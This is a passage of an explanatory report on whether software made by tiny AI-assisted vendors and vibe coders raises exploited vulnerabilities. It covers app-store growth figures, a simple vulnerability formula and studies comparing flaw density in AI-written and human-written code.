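# Security consequences of software shifting to many tiny AI-assisted vendors

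## The argument and the terms it uses

AI models that write code let one or two people build and sell programs that used to take a company, and they let a customer have a program that nobody else uses. Security agencies in Britain and Canada have published warnings about software produced this way, and several research groups have begun to count its flaws. Together, the warnings amount to the argument that software will come from more and smaller makers, that those makers will leave more flaws in it, and that attackers will use the flaws against the makers' customers and anyone further along the supply chain.

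### One firm, forty clinics

Suppose two partners run a hypothetical firm that sells an online booking system to forty clinics. An AI model wrote most of the code, and patients use the system to enter their names, phone numbers and reasons for visiting. The firm is a *tiny vendor*, a business of fewer than about ten people that supplies software to others. If one clinic pays the partners for a separate program that reminds parents about vaccinations, that program is *bespoke software*, meaning software made for one customer or a few. A reminder program that a clinic makes for itself is also bespoke software, though it has no vendor.

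One partner is a programmer. She has a model write the login code, but she decides the design and reads each change before approving it, which is *AI-assisted programming*. The other partner cannot program. He described the calendar page in plain English, clicked around until it seemed to work, and kept it. This is *vibe coding*, in which a person describes the program in ordinary language and accepts the AI's code largely unread. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025, and Martin Fowler (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, treats the advice to "forget that the code even exists" as the central point of Karpathy's post. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in their review *Vibe Coding*, distinguish the two practices by how the person checks the work. The vibe coder runs the program to see whether it is right and does not read the code.

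The term "vibe coding" has since broadened. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, use it for any development in which natural language is the main interface, however much a human reviews the code. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Managing security risks in vibe coding (ITSM.60.043)* (2026) describes a hands-on process with active human review and approval, which is close to the opposite of what Karpathy meant. Karpathy's narrower sense is more useful for a security argument, because what matters is whether anyone able to spot a flaw looked for one.

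Even the narrow sense of vibe coding has no sharp boundary. Jha and colleagues describe six levels of autonomy, from a tool that completes the line a programmer is typing to an agent that starts maintenance work on its own, and the same tool can be at different levels depending on how somebody uses it. Willison (2026), an engineer for 25 years, writes in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I’d like* that he no longer reads every line his coding agents write, even for production software. Researchers measuring vibe coding also have to use a proxy. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, counted a program as vibe-coded if an AI had authored the first commit (a saved change) and at least 90% of all commits and lines. This criterion doesn't show whether anybody read the code.

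The non-programmer built the calendar page on a *building platform*, a hosted service that generates an application from a description and usually also runs it. Lovable, a prominent example, has eight million users, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*.

Suppose a receptionist at one clinic changes a number in the calendar page's web address and sees another clinic's patients. The system has a *vulnerability*, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker can use to do what the owner did not allow. Deng and colleagues found a similar real case, a live healthcare platform that exposed a large volume of customer information because its access checks did not work. Official definitions vary slightly. The US standards agency NIST includes weak procedures and internal controls in its definitions, which CERT/CC, a US centre for coordinating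 vulnerability reports, reproduces in its guide. The CVE Program covers only flaws in a software, firmware, hardware or service component. The definition here includes configuration because, as CERT/CC points out, one badly set permission can leave a single installed copy open to attack even when the product itself is sound.

*Vulnerability density* is the number of vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code, so a booking system of 8,000 lines with four vulnerabilities has a density of 0.5. A *CVE* is a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For example, CVE-2025-48757 concerns sites generated by Lovable whose database access rules were too loose, which let strangers read users' data. Under the CVE Program's *CNA Rules v4.2.0*, many of the organisations that assign CVE numbers are the suppliers of the affected products. The number of CVEs therefore depends partly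 on who reports vulnerabilities, and a two-person firm that fixes a flaw without reporting it, or never notices it, adds nothing to the count.

The booking system also needs a calendar library written by strangers, a text-message service and a hosted database. Each is a *dependency*, outside code or a service that a program needs to work. A *supply-chain attack* reaches its victims through software or a supplier they trust. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) described two from that spring. In one, attackers published doctored releases of a package, with a hidden remote-control program that silently stole credentials. In the other, they compromised an outside AI tool used by an employee of the hosting company Vercel, and through it reached settings belonging to Vercel's customers. The two partners are also a supplier that a clinic trusts, so an attack on them could reach the clinic.

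### Three kinds of producer

Much of the evidence on small-scale software lumps together producers whose risks differ.

When a tiny vendor sells to many customers, as the booking firm does, each flaw in its software reaches all of them, and each repair can too, at least if the vendor runs one copy for everybody. An attacker can sign up as a customer and probe the system for as long as they like.

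A contractor that builds for one customer puts only that customer at risk. A contractor with two staff is also a tiny vendor, but it differs from the others because each of its programs has one customer. Problems are likely to come with time, because the contractor delivers the program and moves to the next job, and three years later perhaps nobody remembers how it works.

An organisation that builds its own software has no vendor. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks AI tools could make "bespoke enough" software cheap to build in-house, The Record reported in March 2026. A clinic that cancels a software subscription and builds a replacement takes over the maintenance and security that the vendor handled, possibly without noticing.

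Several writers see little problem with that last producer. Fowler would limit vibe coding to disposable software that only its author or a few close collaborators use. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for internal tools and prototypes. Willison accepts it for personal tools whose bugs hurt only their owner, but calls vibe coding for other people "grossly irresponsible". But an internal tool can hold other people's private information. The exposed applications in Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) included one for a hospital, with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and one for a school, with recordings of lessons. A source told Axios that people use such tools on behalf of their employers without asking permission.

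An exposed hospital app looks much the same from the outside whether a nurse, a contractor or a two-person firm made it. Deng and colleagues found their programs by searching public code for traces left by coding agents, a method that can pick up work by all three, as well as by many hobbyists. Findings from this mixed sample are decent evidence about AI-built code but weak evidence about how a vendor with paying customers behaves after the sale.

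### The argument in five premises

1. A growing number of the programs in use come from very small teams, or from customers who build for themselves.
2. The code that AI writes for them is at least as flawed, line for line, as the code it replaces.
3. Small teams find and remove a smaller share of their flaws than larger companies do.
4. Small teams share fragile dependencies.
5. Attackers can profit from small targets.

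The conclusion is that attackers will exploit more vulnerabilities each year and that more of the supply chain will run through firms too small to defend it.

Each premise has an ordinary explanation. Rising subscription prices push customers to build their own software or buy from a cheaper vendor. Models trained on public code also learn its mistakes, and a person who cannot read the code cannot catch them. A large company can pay people to handle flaw reports and release fixes, while the booking firm has only two people, who also answer the phone. The firm builds on a platform that many others use, so a flaw in the platform affects them all. The Next Web reported such a flaw in Lovable's own programming interface. AI now also helps unskilled attackers, so it takes less effort to attack a firm that was never worth an expert's time.

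Moving the same amount of equally flawed code from a large firm to a small one changes nothing by itself, so the argument depends on either more code in total or worse upkeep. It depends most on the claim about attackers, since a flaw that nobody exploits does no harm. The claim about code quality gets most of the public attention, but the arithmetic below shows that the argument holds without it.

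### The opposing argument

The opposing side argues that the software AI would replace is already insecure. In a March 2026 speech, NCSC head Richard Horne called manually produced software "consistently vulnerable" and saw a huge opportunity, with some risk, in disrupting it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, he also said that AI tools could transform security if they were trained well and wrote code that was secure by design. On this view, vulnerability density could fall so far that the extra code hardly matters.

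Most of the rest of the argument comes from *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026) by Bruce Schneier, a writer on security. Schneier uses "instant software" to mean programs that an AI writes on demand for one person, organisation or network. An outside attacker usually has no copy of such a program to study, and if the owner deletes it after a week, its flaws disappear too. Attackers also make the effort of finding a flaw worthwhile by using it on many victims, which is harder when every victim runs different code. Defenders can use AI too, and patching a flaw they find removes it permanently.

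The small firm may even repair flaws faster. Large organisations test an update before they install it, because a bad update can break other systems, and attackers exploit the delay. The booking firm runs one copy and can fix it for forty clinics in an afternoon. Its reliance on a platform is a risk but could also protect it. The NCSC has asked what hosting platforms could protect an organisation's data even when the code on them is poor, and such a platform would protect thousands of careless builders at once.

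Software production may not move very far. Willison compares building your own software to plumbing your own house by following videos, which is possible, though most people would rather hire a plumber. Willison also expects large companies to want a customer database that other large companies have already used for six months.

Schneier presents this as optimistic speculation and says where it could fail. Today's instant software is generally full of vulnerabilities. Much of it will stay on networks for years, and some will end up in shared libraries where attackers can download it. AI may also prove worse at repairing flaws than at finding them. The calendar page suggests a further gap, because its attacker needs only a browser and the idea of changing a number, not the source code.

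### Counting exploited flaws

The two sides disagree about the sizes of five quantities, and a simple model multiplies them together:

exploited vulnerabilities per year = N × L × d × s × p

- N is the number of distinct programs in use. The booking system counts once, although forty clinics use it. If each clinic built its own, N would go up by 39.
- L is the average length of a program, in thousands of lines.
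- d is the vulnerability density.
- s is the share of vulnerabilities that the maker leaves unfixed.
- p is the chance that an attacker exploits a given remaining vulnerability within the year.

The product of the first three terms is the number of flaws that makers write. The term s reduces this to the flaws that remain, and p reduces it further to the flaws that attackers use. The first premise concerns N, the second d, the third s and the fifth p.

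Official warnings already include a version of this arithmetic. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports that Horne cited NCSC research which found that defects per line are roughly static while the source code in systems doubles every 42 months. At that rate, code grows by about 22% a year, and so do defects if their density stays the same. Some of any future rise in defects would therefore presumably have happened without tiny vendors.

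The following table uses invented numbers to compare a market before and after a shift to small makers, assuming AI halves the density.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| N, programs in use | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| L, thousands of lines each | 50 | 10 |
| d, vulnerabilities per thousand lines | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Vulnerabilities written | 50,000 | 40,000 |
| s, share left unfixed | 20% | 50% |
| Vulnerabilities remaining | 10,000 | 20,000 |
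| p, yearly chance of exploitation | 1% | 0.8% |
| Exploited per year | 100 | 160 |

The new programs are shorter, their code has half as many flaws per line, and each remaining flaw is a little less likely to attract an attacker. Exploited flaws still rise by 60%, because the new makers leave half their flaws unfixed. This increase is easy to erase. With the rest of the second column unchanged, the total falls back to 100 if p is 0.5%, if the new makers leave about 31% of their flaws unfixed, or if there are only 5,000 programs.

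Real values are hard to find. The median program that Deng and colleagues collected had 8,254 lines, and the 200 they audited had 0.41 vulnerabilities per thousand lines, so the second column's values for L and d are not absurd. But density fell with length, from 0.85 in programs of up to 5,000 lines to 0.22 in those above 20,000. The first figure is rough because only 15 programs were that small. If the pattern holds, splitting one large program into many small ones raises d as it lowers L, and it is safer to apply the formula to each kind of producer separately and add the results.

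We have at best a hint of the value of p. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 vulnerabilities received CVEs in 2025, and that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed about 400 as newly exploited, or roughly one for every hundred CVEs. Both figures cover only flaws that somebody reported or noticed, and a flaw in one clinic's private reminder program will probably never appear in either.

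Shared dependencies fit the model worst. If L covers only the maker's own lines, the formula misses flaws in the calendar library. If L includes the library, the formula counts each library flaw once for every program that uses the library. The formula also gives an average, which doesn't show that attackers can use a flaw in a popular library against all those programs in the same week.

The total also does not measure damage, because a flaw that exposes the patients of forty clinics and a flaw that lets a stranger edit one clinic's lunch rota each add one to it.

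## Whether software production is moving to very small teams

The formula's N, the number of distinct programs in use, is hard to measure because no register of programs exists and each available count covers only one part of the market. Programs should still be easier to count than flaws.

Counting new software firms and solo founders would test the premise most directly, but the data would be awkward to collect. Company registers include firms that never finish a product and leave out part-time programmers who sell software under their own names. They also don't record a new firm when a two-person web design studio starts selling booking systems. App stores name a publisher for every app but give no staff numbers, and one publisher can release fifty apps. Counts of programs and code are only indirect evidence about tiny vendors, because they cannot separate new one-person firms from large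 companies that ship more.

### New apps

The clearest rise is in Apple's App Store. According to data from the research firm Sensor Tower, reported by The Information, the number of new apps there fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024, then grew by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000. In the first quarter of 2026, the store added 235,800 new apps, up 84% on a year earlier. TechSpot (2026), also using Sensor Tower data, gives almost 560,000 for January to June, which implies roughly 108,000 a month in the second quarter. If that pace held, the store passed its 2016 record of 890,000 new apps around the end of September.

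Trackers differ on the size of the rise. Appfigures' *The App Store Just Logged Its Biggest Release Year* (2025) counts 448,000 new apps in 2024 and 557,000 in 2025, an increase of 24%. It was published on 5 December, so it may lack most of that month. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* (2026) reports that Appfigures put growth at 60% for the first quarter of 2026, but advises taking such reports with "a large grain of salt". The best independent check is Demirer, Musolff and Yang's *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), which builds its own monthly series from repeated snapshots of four marketplaces. In that series, new apps for Apple devices ran at 30,000 to 50,000 a month from 2023 to early 2025 and reached about 100,000 in April 2026, which fits Sensor Tower's figures well.

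Other marketplaces have changed less. Google's Android store added more than 120,000 new apps a month in the middle of 2020. By January 2025 the monthly number was down to roughly 42,000, and it has since recovered to about 60,000. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, but the increase began in 2024, before coding agents were common. SourceForge, an older site for desktop programs, shows no acceleration.

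TechSpot attributes the App Store surge mainly to people with little or no coding experience. Its numbers support this only weakly, because it counts just "tens of thousands" of apps made with tools such as Replit and Bolt.new, out of more than half a million. Many of the rest may come from programmers who now work faster.

N is the number of programs in use, and use has barely grown. App Store downloads rose 3% in 2025 and 2% in the first half of 2026, according to TechSpot. Demirer and colleagues found that the total ratings or downloads each month's new apps received in their first three months were flat or falling in the Apple, Android and Chrome stores. On Apple's store, the share of new apps with at least ten ratings after three months fell from about 21% to 14% during 2025. Releases would have had to grow by half to keep the number of such apps level. Sensor Tower put the growth in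 releases that year at 30%, so the number of new apps with even a small audience may not have grown.

This matters less for business software. The booking system used by forty clinics would probably collect fewer than ten ratings and look like a failure on this measure, although it holds thousands of patients' details. It might not be in an app store at all, since it runs in a browser. Demirer and colleagues note that their data leave out most enterprise and internal software, the categories that include bespoke programs.

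### Applications on building platforms

Figures from app-building platforms cover some of that missing software, but they come from the companies that sell the service. When announcing a new round of investment, Lovable (2026) said that people had created more than 60 million projects on its platform since November 2024 and that applications built there receive over 900 million visits a month.

A project can be anything from a working shop to a page abandoned after ten minutes. The two figures still limit how many can be in use, because the average is only 15 visits per project per month. If a program in real use gets at least 100 visits a month, no more than 9 million projects are in real use, and if it gets at least 1,000, no more than 900,000 are. The true numbers are probably well below these ceilings, since a few popular sites presumably take much of the traffic. Even so, the higher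 ceiling is about sixteen times the number of apps that Apple's store added in half a year, so if N is rising steeply anywhere, it is probably here.

Lovable also says its users include staff at nearly two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. A company counts even if only one employee has tried the product, so the figure is weak evidence that large companies rely on what their staff build with it.

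### Customers who replace a subscription

Shares in software and cloud companies fell sharply in February 2026 as investors feared that customers would build their own tools and stop paying for subscriptions, according to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks* (SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent and use online). The fall reflects what investors expect and does not show that customers are building their own tools. For instance, a customer who threatens to build a replacement may get a discount and stay, which reduces the vendor's revenue without creating any new software.

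The NCSC discussed the sell-off the next month, calling it "a billion-dollar wobble" in a blog post that Infosecurity Magazine attributes to Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture. The post's evidence that customers were switching was anecdotal. It described developers who had built replacements for subscription products within hours, often because a price had gone up or the vendor had restricted a feature.

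The NCSC forecast that "bespoke enough" software could disrupt the subscription business over several years, at a pace that depends on how complex a system is and how much risk its owner will accept. Chismon could "easily imagine" that only subscription firms that are hard to copy would survive. A firm might be safe because its service has become critical to a customer's business, it meets a regulatory requirement, or it holds a critical mass of data from many customers. By those tests the booking firm is vulnerable, while a large payroll provider is probably safe.

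The forecast is more cautious than the reaction to it. The agency said that the balance of cost and effort was shifting and that more organisations would soon choose differently. Computer Weekly's *Cyber pros must grasp the vibe coding nettle, says NCSC chief* points out that it did not predict that organisations would suddenly replace their customer-management systems. The agency's post also called vibe coding an "intolerable risk" for many organisations at present, so an organisation that took the advice would wait for better tools before cancelling anything.

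Some who switch will also switch back. *What you can't vibe code* (2026) describes a team that replaced its issue tracker with a home-made tool in March 2026 and had returned to a subscription by July, because upkeep was taking time from its real work. One team proves little, but a count of cancelled subscriptions would include temporary switches like this one, so counting the programs still in use a year later would better measure lasting change.

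### More code than finished software

Studies of programmers help explain why a large rise in coding shows up as a modest rise in products. Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft usage records for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. Adopting every generation of tool, from autocomplete to unsupervised agents, raised commits by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%.

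The same fading appears for each tool. The middle column covers autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types. The right-hand column covers agents that write and edit code alongside the developer, measured separately.

| Increase after adoption | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
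| Pull requests (changes proposed for review) | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, and the two are poor substitutes. Put simply, if the earlier stage produces x times as much and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage produces

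(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Autocomplete raised lines 3.28-fold, and the formula turns this into a 1.54-fold rise in files, against a measured 1.51. Applying it four more times predicts 9% more releases, against a measured 10%. However large x becomes, the result never goes above 1.59, so unlimited free code would raise the next stage's output by at most 59%.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because Demirer and colleagues chose the two constants to match these same autocomplete figures, and they describe the model as highly stylised. The agents' results already exceed the 59% ceiling for files, presumably because agents also do some of the later work. The gap between code and products may therefore narrow as agents improve.

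The human effort in the model is mostly reading, testing and launching. A vibe coder skips the reading, so the limit that the study found among GitHub developers may hardly apply to the partner who made the calendar page. Releases are also an imperfect measure of N, because the tenth version of an old program counts as much as the first version of a new one.

Larger companies are producing more as well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company whose technology chief had told engineers to double their merged pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Much of this was a company-wide rise that the study could not tie to individual developers' use of AI, and its main estimate of the AI effect is a 1.46-fold increase. Like the GitHub commit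 figures, pull request counts measure activity and do not show that customers received twice as much software.

The extra output doubled each reviewer's load at the company. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, although that is a coarse measure of quality.

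Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from zero. The newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause. But if old code does reduce the gains from AI, new firms with no old code would have an advantage over established ones using the same tools, and that would favour tiny vendors.

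### Shorter programs and total code

A bespoke program may need far fewer lines than the general product it replaces. For example, a clinic that only wants to send vaccination reminders doesn't need the product's payroll module or its support for twelve languages. N could then rise while the total amount of code, N × L, stays the same or falls, and the first premise would be much weaker.

Bespoke software need not increase the total amount of code if each new program replaces one product. In the invented table above, an old program had 50,000 lines and a new one 10,000, so retiring one old product makes room for five new programs. But a subscription product serves many customers from one set of code. If forty clinics each leave the same product and build their own, they create 400,000 lines to replace 50,000. Those 50,000 lines also remain until the vendor closes the product, which it won't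 do while other clinics still pay.

The objection holds for the individual clinic, which now depends on 10,000 lines of code instead of 50,000. Whether the clinic is safer depends on how good that code is and who maintains it.

AI-written programs also probably won't be short. Based on figures from Demirer et al., developers working with agents changed about seven times as many lines per release as before. Programs did not necessarily become seven times longer, because the count includes rewritten and deleted lines, and agents write wordy code. In He et al., AI-written pull requests made after the order to double output changed about 56% more lines than others by the same author in the same month. Neither study looked at bespoke software, which could still be small when a customer has a narrow need.

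### Growth that predates AI

The usual evidence that total code is growing anyway is Horne's figure that the source code in systems doubles every 42 months, with defects per line roughly flat. ITPro credits this to NCSC research but names no study. The growth rate probably comes from *The Long-Term Growth Rate of Evolving Software*, a 2017 study by Les Hatton, Diomidis Spinellis and Michiel van Genuchten, whose main finding is worded very similarly. If so, it describes the years before AI wrote much code. It also describes how individual systems grow (L), not how many new programs appear. The flat defect rate has no named source either.

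At the company that He and colleagues studied, the code grew from about 4 million to 6.5 million lines between 2024 and 2026. If that growth took the full 28 months of the study, the code was doubling every 40 months, almost exactly the old rate, even though AI wrote about 90% of pull requests by the end. The figures are rounded and come from one firm, but they suggest that AI has so far not changed the growth of code much inside established companies.

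### Measurements and forecasts

Researchers have measured a large rise in coding activity and a smaller rise in releases. The number of new apps in Apple's store rose 60% by Appfigures' count and 84% by Sensor Tower's in the year to the first quarter of 2026, though downloads have barely grown. The displacement of subscription software is a forecast, supported so far by a fall in share prices and some anecdotes.

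The invented table assumed eight times as many programs after the shift, and no app store has grown nearly that much. An increase of that size would have to come from web applications and in-house tools, where the best available figure is one platform's count of its own projects. The number of programs there is plausibly rising quickly, since the tools are cheap and many people have tried them. Any split of the new programs among tiny vendors, customers and large companies is still a guess.

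## Vulnerabilities in AI-written code compared with human-written code

AI models write much of the code in the new programs, whoever makes them, so the next term of the formula is d, the vulnerability density. The second premise is that this code is at least as flawed, line for line, as the code it replaces. Much of the best-known evidence covers only AI-written code, without comparing it to human-written code.

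Researchers measure flaws in three main ways. Some give a model a small task that invites a known flaw and check whether its code contains that flaw, which shows what the model produces when nobody corrects it. Others run an automatic scanner over real projects, so the result also reflects whatever the developers changed before they committed the code. A few start from published CVEs and trace each one back to the commit that introduced it. This method finds real flaws but misses any that nobody reported.

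### Tasks with known traps

In *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), an early test of GitHub's Copilot, Hammond Pearce and colleagues at New York University had Copilot complete programs at points where an insecure answer was easy to write. About 40% of the completions were vulnerable. The AI Downside's *How Secure Is the Code Your AI Writes?* (2026) groups this result with a Stanford experiment and tests by the security firm Veracode, and says all three found flaws in roughly 40 to 45% of AI code. The agreement means little, because the Stanford experiment compared developers with and without an AI assistant (those with one wrote less secure code and trusted it more), and the other two studies gave different tasks to different models. When researchers choose tasks that invite security mistakes, the percentage of vulnerable code depends heavily on how easy those mistakes are to make.

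Veracode has repeated its test several times since July 2025, so its results give the best record of change. The firm asks each model for ordinary code in Python, C#, JavaScript and Java without mentioning security, then checks the code for four types of flaw: SQL injection, cross-site scripting, log injection and weak cryptography. With SQL injection, text that a user types becomes part of a command to the database. With cross-site scripting, a patient could type code into the booking system's "reason for visit" box, and it would run in the receptionist's browser. Log injection lets an outsider forge entries in a program's activity log.

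Models passed an average of 55% of the security tests in 2025 and 56% in July 2026, when GPT-5.5 led with 68%, according to Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). In October 2026, 18 models averaged 62%, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol shared first place with 73%. Veracode (2026) called that a record, up from a previous high of 68%, but GPT-5 Mini had already scored 72% a year earlier (Veracode, 2025). The top score has therefore risen by one point in a year, which is less than one task if the test still has the 80 it had in July. The six-point rise in the average is more interesting, although the July and October rounds covered different models, which may explain some of the rise.

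Vonk (2026) points out in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* that nearly all of the gain is in one type of flaw. The pass rate stayed at about 87% for weak cryptography and 83% for SQL injection, and rose from 15% to 18% for cross-site scripting. Log injection, the fourth type, must therefore account for most of the gain. If the four types count equally, its pass rate must have risen by about 20 points. With cross-site scripting at 18%, a vibe coder who asks the models of autumn 2026 for a form and a page that displays the answers is still likely to get that flaw.

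These scores measure security separately from whether the code works. Veracode (2026) reported that close to 100% of the code in the July round passed its syntax check, which shows only that the code is valid. A booking page can compile and still put two patients in the same slot. A page that does nothing would pass most security checks. A more useful test would count the programs that both work correctly and resist attack.

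The bigger gap for the second premise is that no human programmers did the same tasks, so the 38% failure rate has no human baseline. People also make these mistakes when a request doesn't mention security. Veracode sells security testing, so it has a commercial reason to stress the failures. The tests still fairly represent one situation in the booking firm, where the partner who cannot program asks for a calendar page and would not think to ask for a safe one.

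### What scanners count

Scanners such as Semgrep and CodeQL read code without running it and report patterns that often cause vulnerabilities, such as a database command assembled from pieces of text. If the only text inserted into the command is a clinic's name set by the programmer, the finding is a false alarm because an attacker can't control that text. Someone has to check each finding by hand, or attack the running program, to know whether it is a vulnerability.

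Scanners also miss flaws. The flaw the receptionist found in the calendar page is serious, but the code behind it may look normal because it fetches the appointment the user asked for. The scanner cannot detect that this user shouldn't have access to it.

The number of findings depends on the scanner, the rules and the way of counting. In the three studies below, human-written code has between 0.12 and 13.6 findings per thousand lines, a hundredfold range that surely comes more from these differences in method than from differences between programmers. Only comparisons within a study are meaningful, so the 0.47 findings per thousand lines that one study reports for vibe-coded commits cannot be compared with the density of 0.41 from Deng and colleagues' audit, although the two numbers are close.

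### Scans of code from real coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest view of agents at work. It collects almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects whose developers had installed a tool that logs their sessions with coding agents and records whether the agent or the human wrote each line of a commit. The researchers ran Semgrep on each project before and after every commit and counted the findings that appeared or disappeared in the files the commit touched.

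The study divides the sessions into three kinds. In 25%, the human wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other things, such as explaining existing code. In 34%, the human and the agent each wrote some of the code. In the other 41%, which the study calls vibe coding, the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines. The first two rows of the table are from the study, and the third is the difference between them.

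| Scanner findings per thousand added lines | Human only | Human and agent | Vibe-coded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Fixed | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Net increase | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

Commits that a human and an agent wrote together introduced slightly more findings than human-only commits but also fixed more, so the net increase was about the same. Vibe-coded commits introduced nearly four times as many findings as human-only commits, and their net increase was about five times as large.

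The exact size of that gap is uncertain. A single rule produced 33% of all findings. It flags a project whose automated build refers to an outside component by a label that the component's owner can later point at different code. That is a real supply-chain risk but not a vulnerability in the finished program, and the study doesn't show how the rule's findings divide among the three kinds of session. Developers may also give agents different work from what they do themselves. If they vibe-code new web applications and write small fixes by hand, part of the gap comes from the difference in tasks.

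The human-only rate may also be too low for a fair comparison. Across all commits, the study reports 0.13 findings per thousand lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure covers the same commits, the vibe-coded ones contain at most about 6% of the lines, even though they come from 41% of the sessions, so the remaining commits must be far larger on average. Very large commits often contain copied libraries or machine-generated files. Thousands of such lines with few findings would lower the human-only rate and make vibe coding look worse by comparison.

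Like Deng and colleagues' criterion, the 99% rule doesn't measure whether anybody read the code. Users in the study pushed back after about 46% of their prompts, regardless of session type, and the researchers' classifier labeled the user an expert who corrects details in 37% of the vibe-coding sessions. So the sample includes many careful people. It is also limited to developers who chose to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

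### Human code matched with AI code

Two studies from 2026 compare AI code with closely similar human code, and they seem to disagree.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) identified AI code by finding comments in which developers credited an AI, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and taking the function or file that each comment described. It matched each piece with up to two pieces of human code in the same project and language, of similar length where possible, from before the project's first sign of AI use. This gave about 44,000 AI pieces and 81,000 human ones. CodeQL raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code, 26% fewer than the 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. The rates of high-risk alerts were practically equal, at 0.514 for AI code and 0.52 for human code.

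Much of that 26% gap has little to do with security. The most common alerts in both groups concern unused variables and code that never runs, which make up 51% of the human alerts and 45% of the AI ones. Without them, AI code has about 5.6 alerts per thousand lines and human code about 6.6, which narrows the gap to 16%. High-risk alerts were more frequent in AI code than in human code for C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and less frequent for C++, Java and Python.

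The sample leans towards AI code that somebody checked. A developer who labels a function "generated by ChatGPT" has probably read it and may be careful in other ways too. The AI-involved commits were also small, and developers made fewer of them in the month before a release. Even so, files with AI code needed more follow-up changes over the next 30 and 90 days than their human-written counterparts.

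The September study, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), tests AI-written code that no developer has reviewed or corrected. The researchers collected 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from public projects. They had three AI models write each function again from its short description and opening line, then scanned all the versions with Semgrep. The table gives both the share of functions with at least one security finding and the number of findings per thousand lines, because the two measures give different results.

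| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python: functions with a finding | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
| Python: findings per thousand lines | 7.1 | 20.6 | 24.8 | 16.6 |
| Java: functions with a finding | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Java: findings per thousand lines | 3.7 | 15.0 | 45.4 | 14.0 |
| C: functions with a finding | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |
| C: findings per thousand lines | 7.8 | 11.8 | 25.2 | 10.5 |

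The study reports the shares, while the densities are approximate because they are calculated from its totals and average function lengths. In Python and Java, AI code does worse on both measures. In C, the shares are close, and human code has the most findings in total. Half of those are classic buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. AI code still looks worse per line in C, because the AI functions are only about half as long as the human ones.

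The formula depends on L × d, the number of flaws in a program that does a given job. By that measure, the OpenAI model's C code had 17% fewer findings than the human code, and its Python code had 56% more. The AI and human code may not do the same job, though. Improta and colleagues suspect that the AI functions are short because they leave out error handling and code for unusual cases, which a clinic would eventually need.

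Qwen's share in C is low partly because about 16% of its C functions were empty or malformed, and a scanner cannot find a flaw in code it cannot parse. The types of finding also differ. In Python, about half of the findings in human-written code were low-severity warnings about unchecked errors, while the OpenAI model's code had six times as many findings of command injection, a flaw that can let an attacker run commands on the server.

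The three models are old by the standards of late 2026. The researchers also tested the newer Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers had a security finding. They chose those tasks because earlier code for them had many problems, so the result is a poor guide to ordinary work and isn't comparable with the figures in the table.

The developer's role explains most of the disagreement between the two studies. In the March study, a developer had kept the code, labelled it and put it into a project, whereas the code in the September study came straight from the model.

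### Tracing published vulnerabilities to their authors

Scanner findings may be false alarms, so some researchers start from confirmed flaws and try to determine whether a person or an AI wrote the code. This is difficult because code doesn't reliably show which one wrote it.

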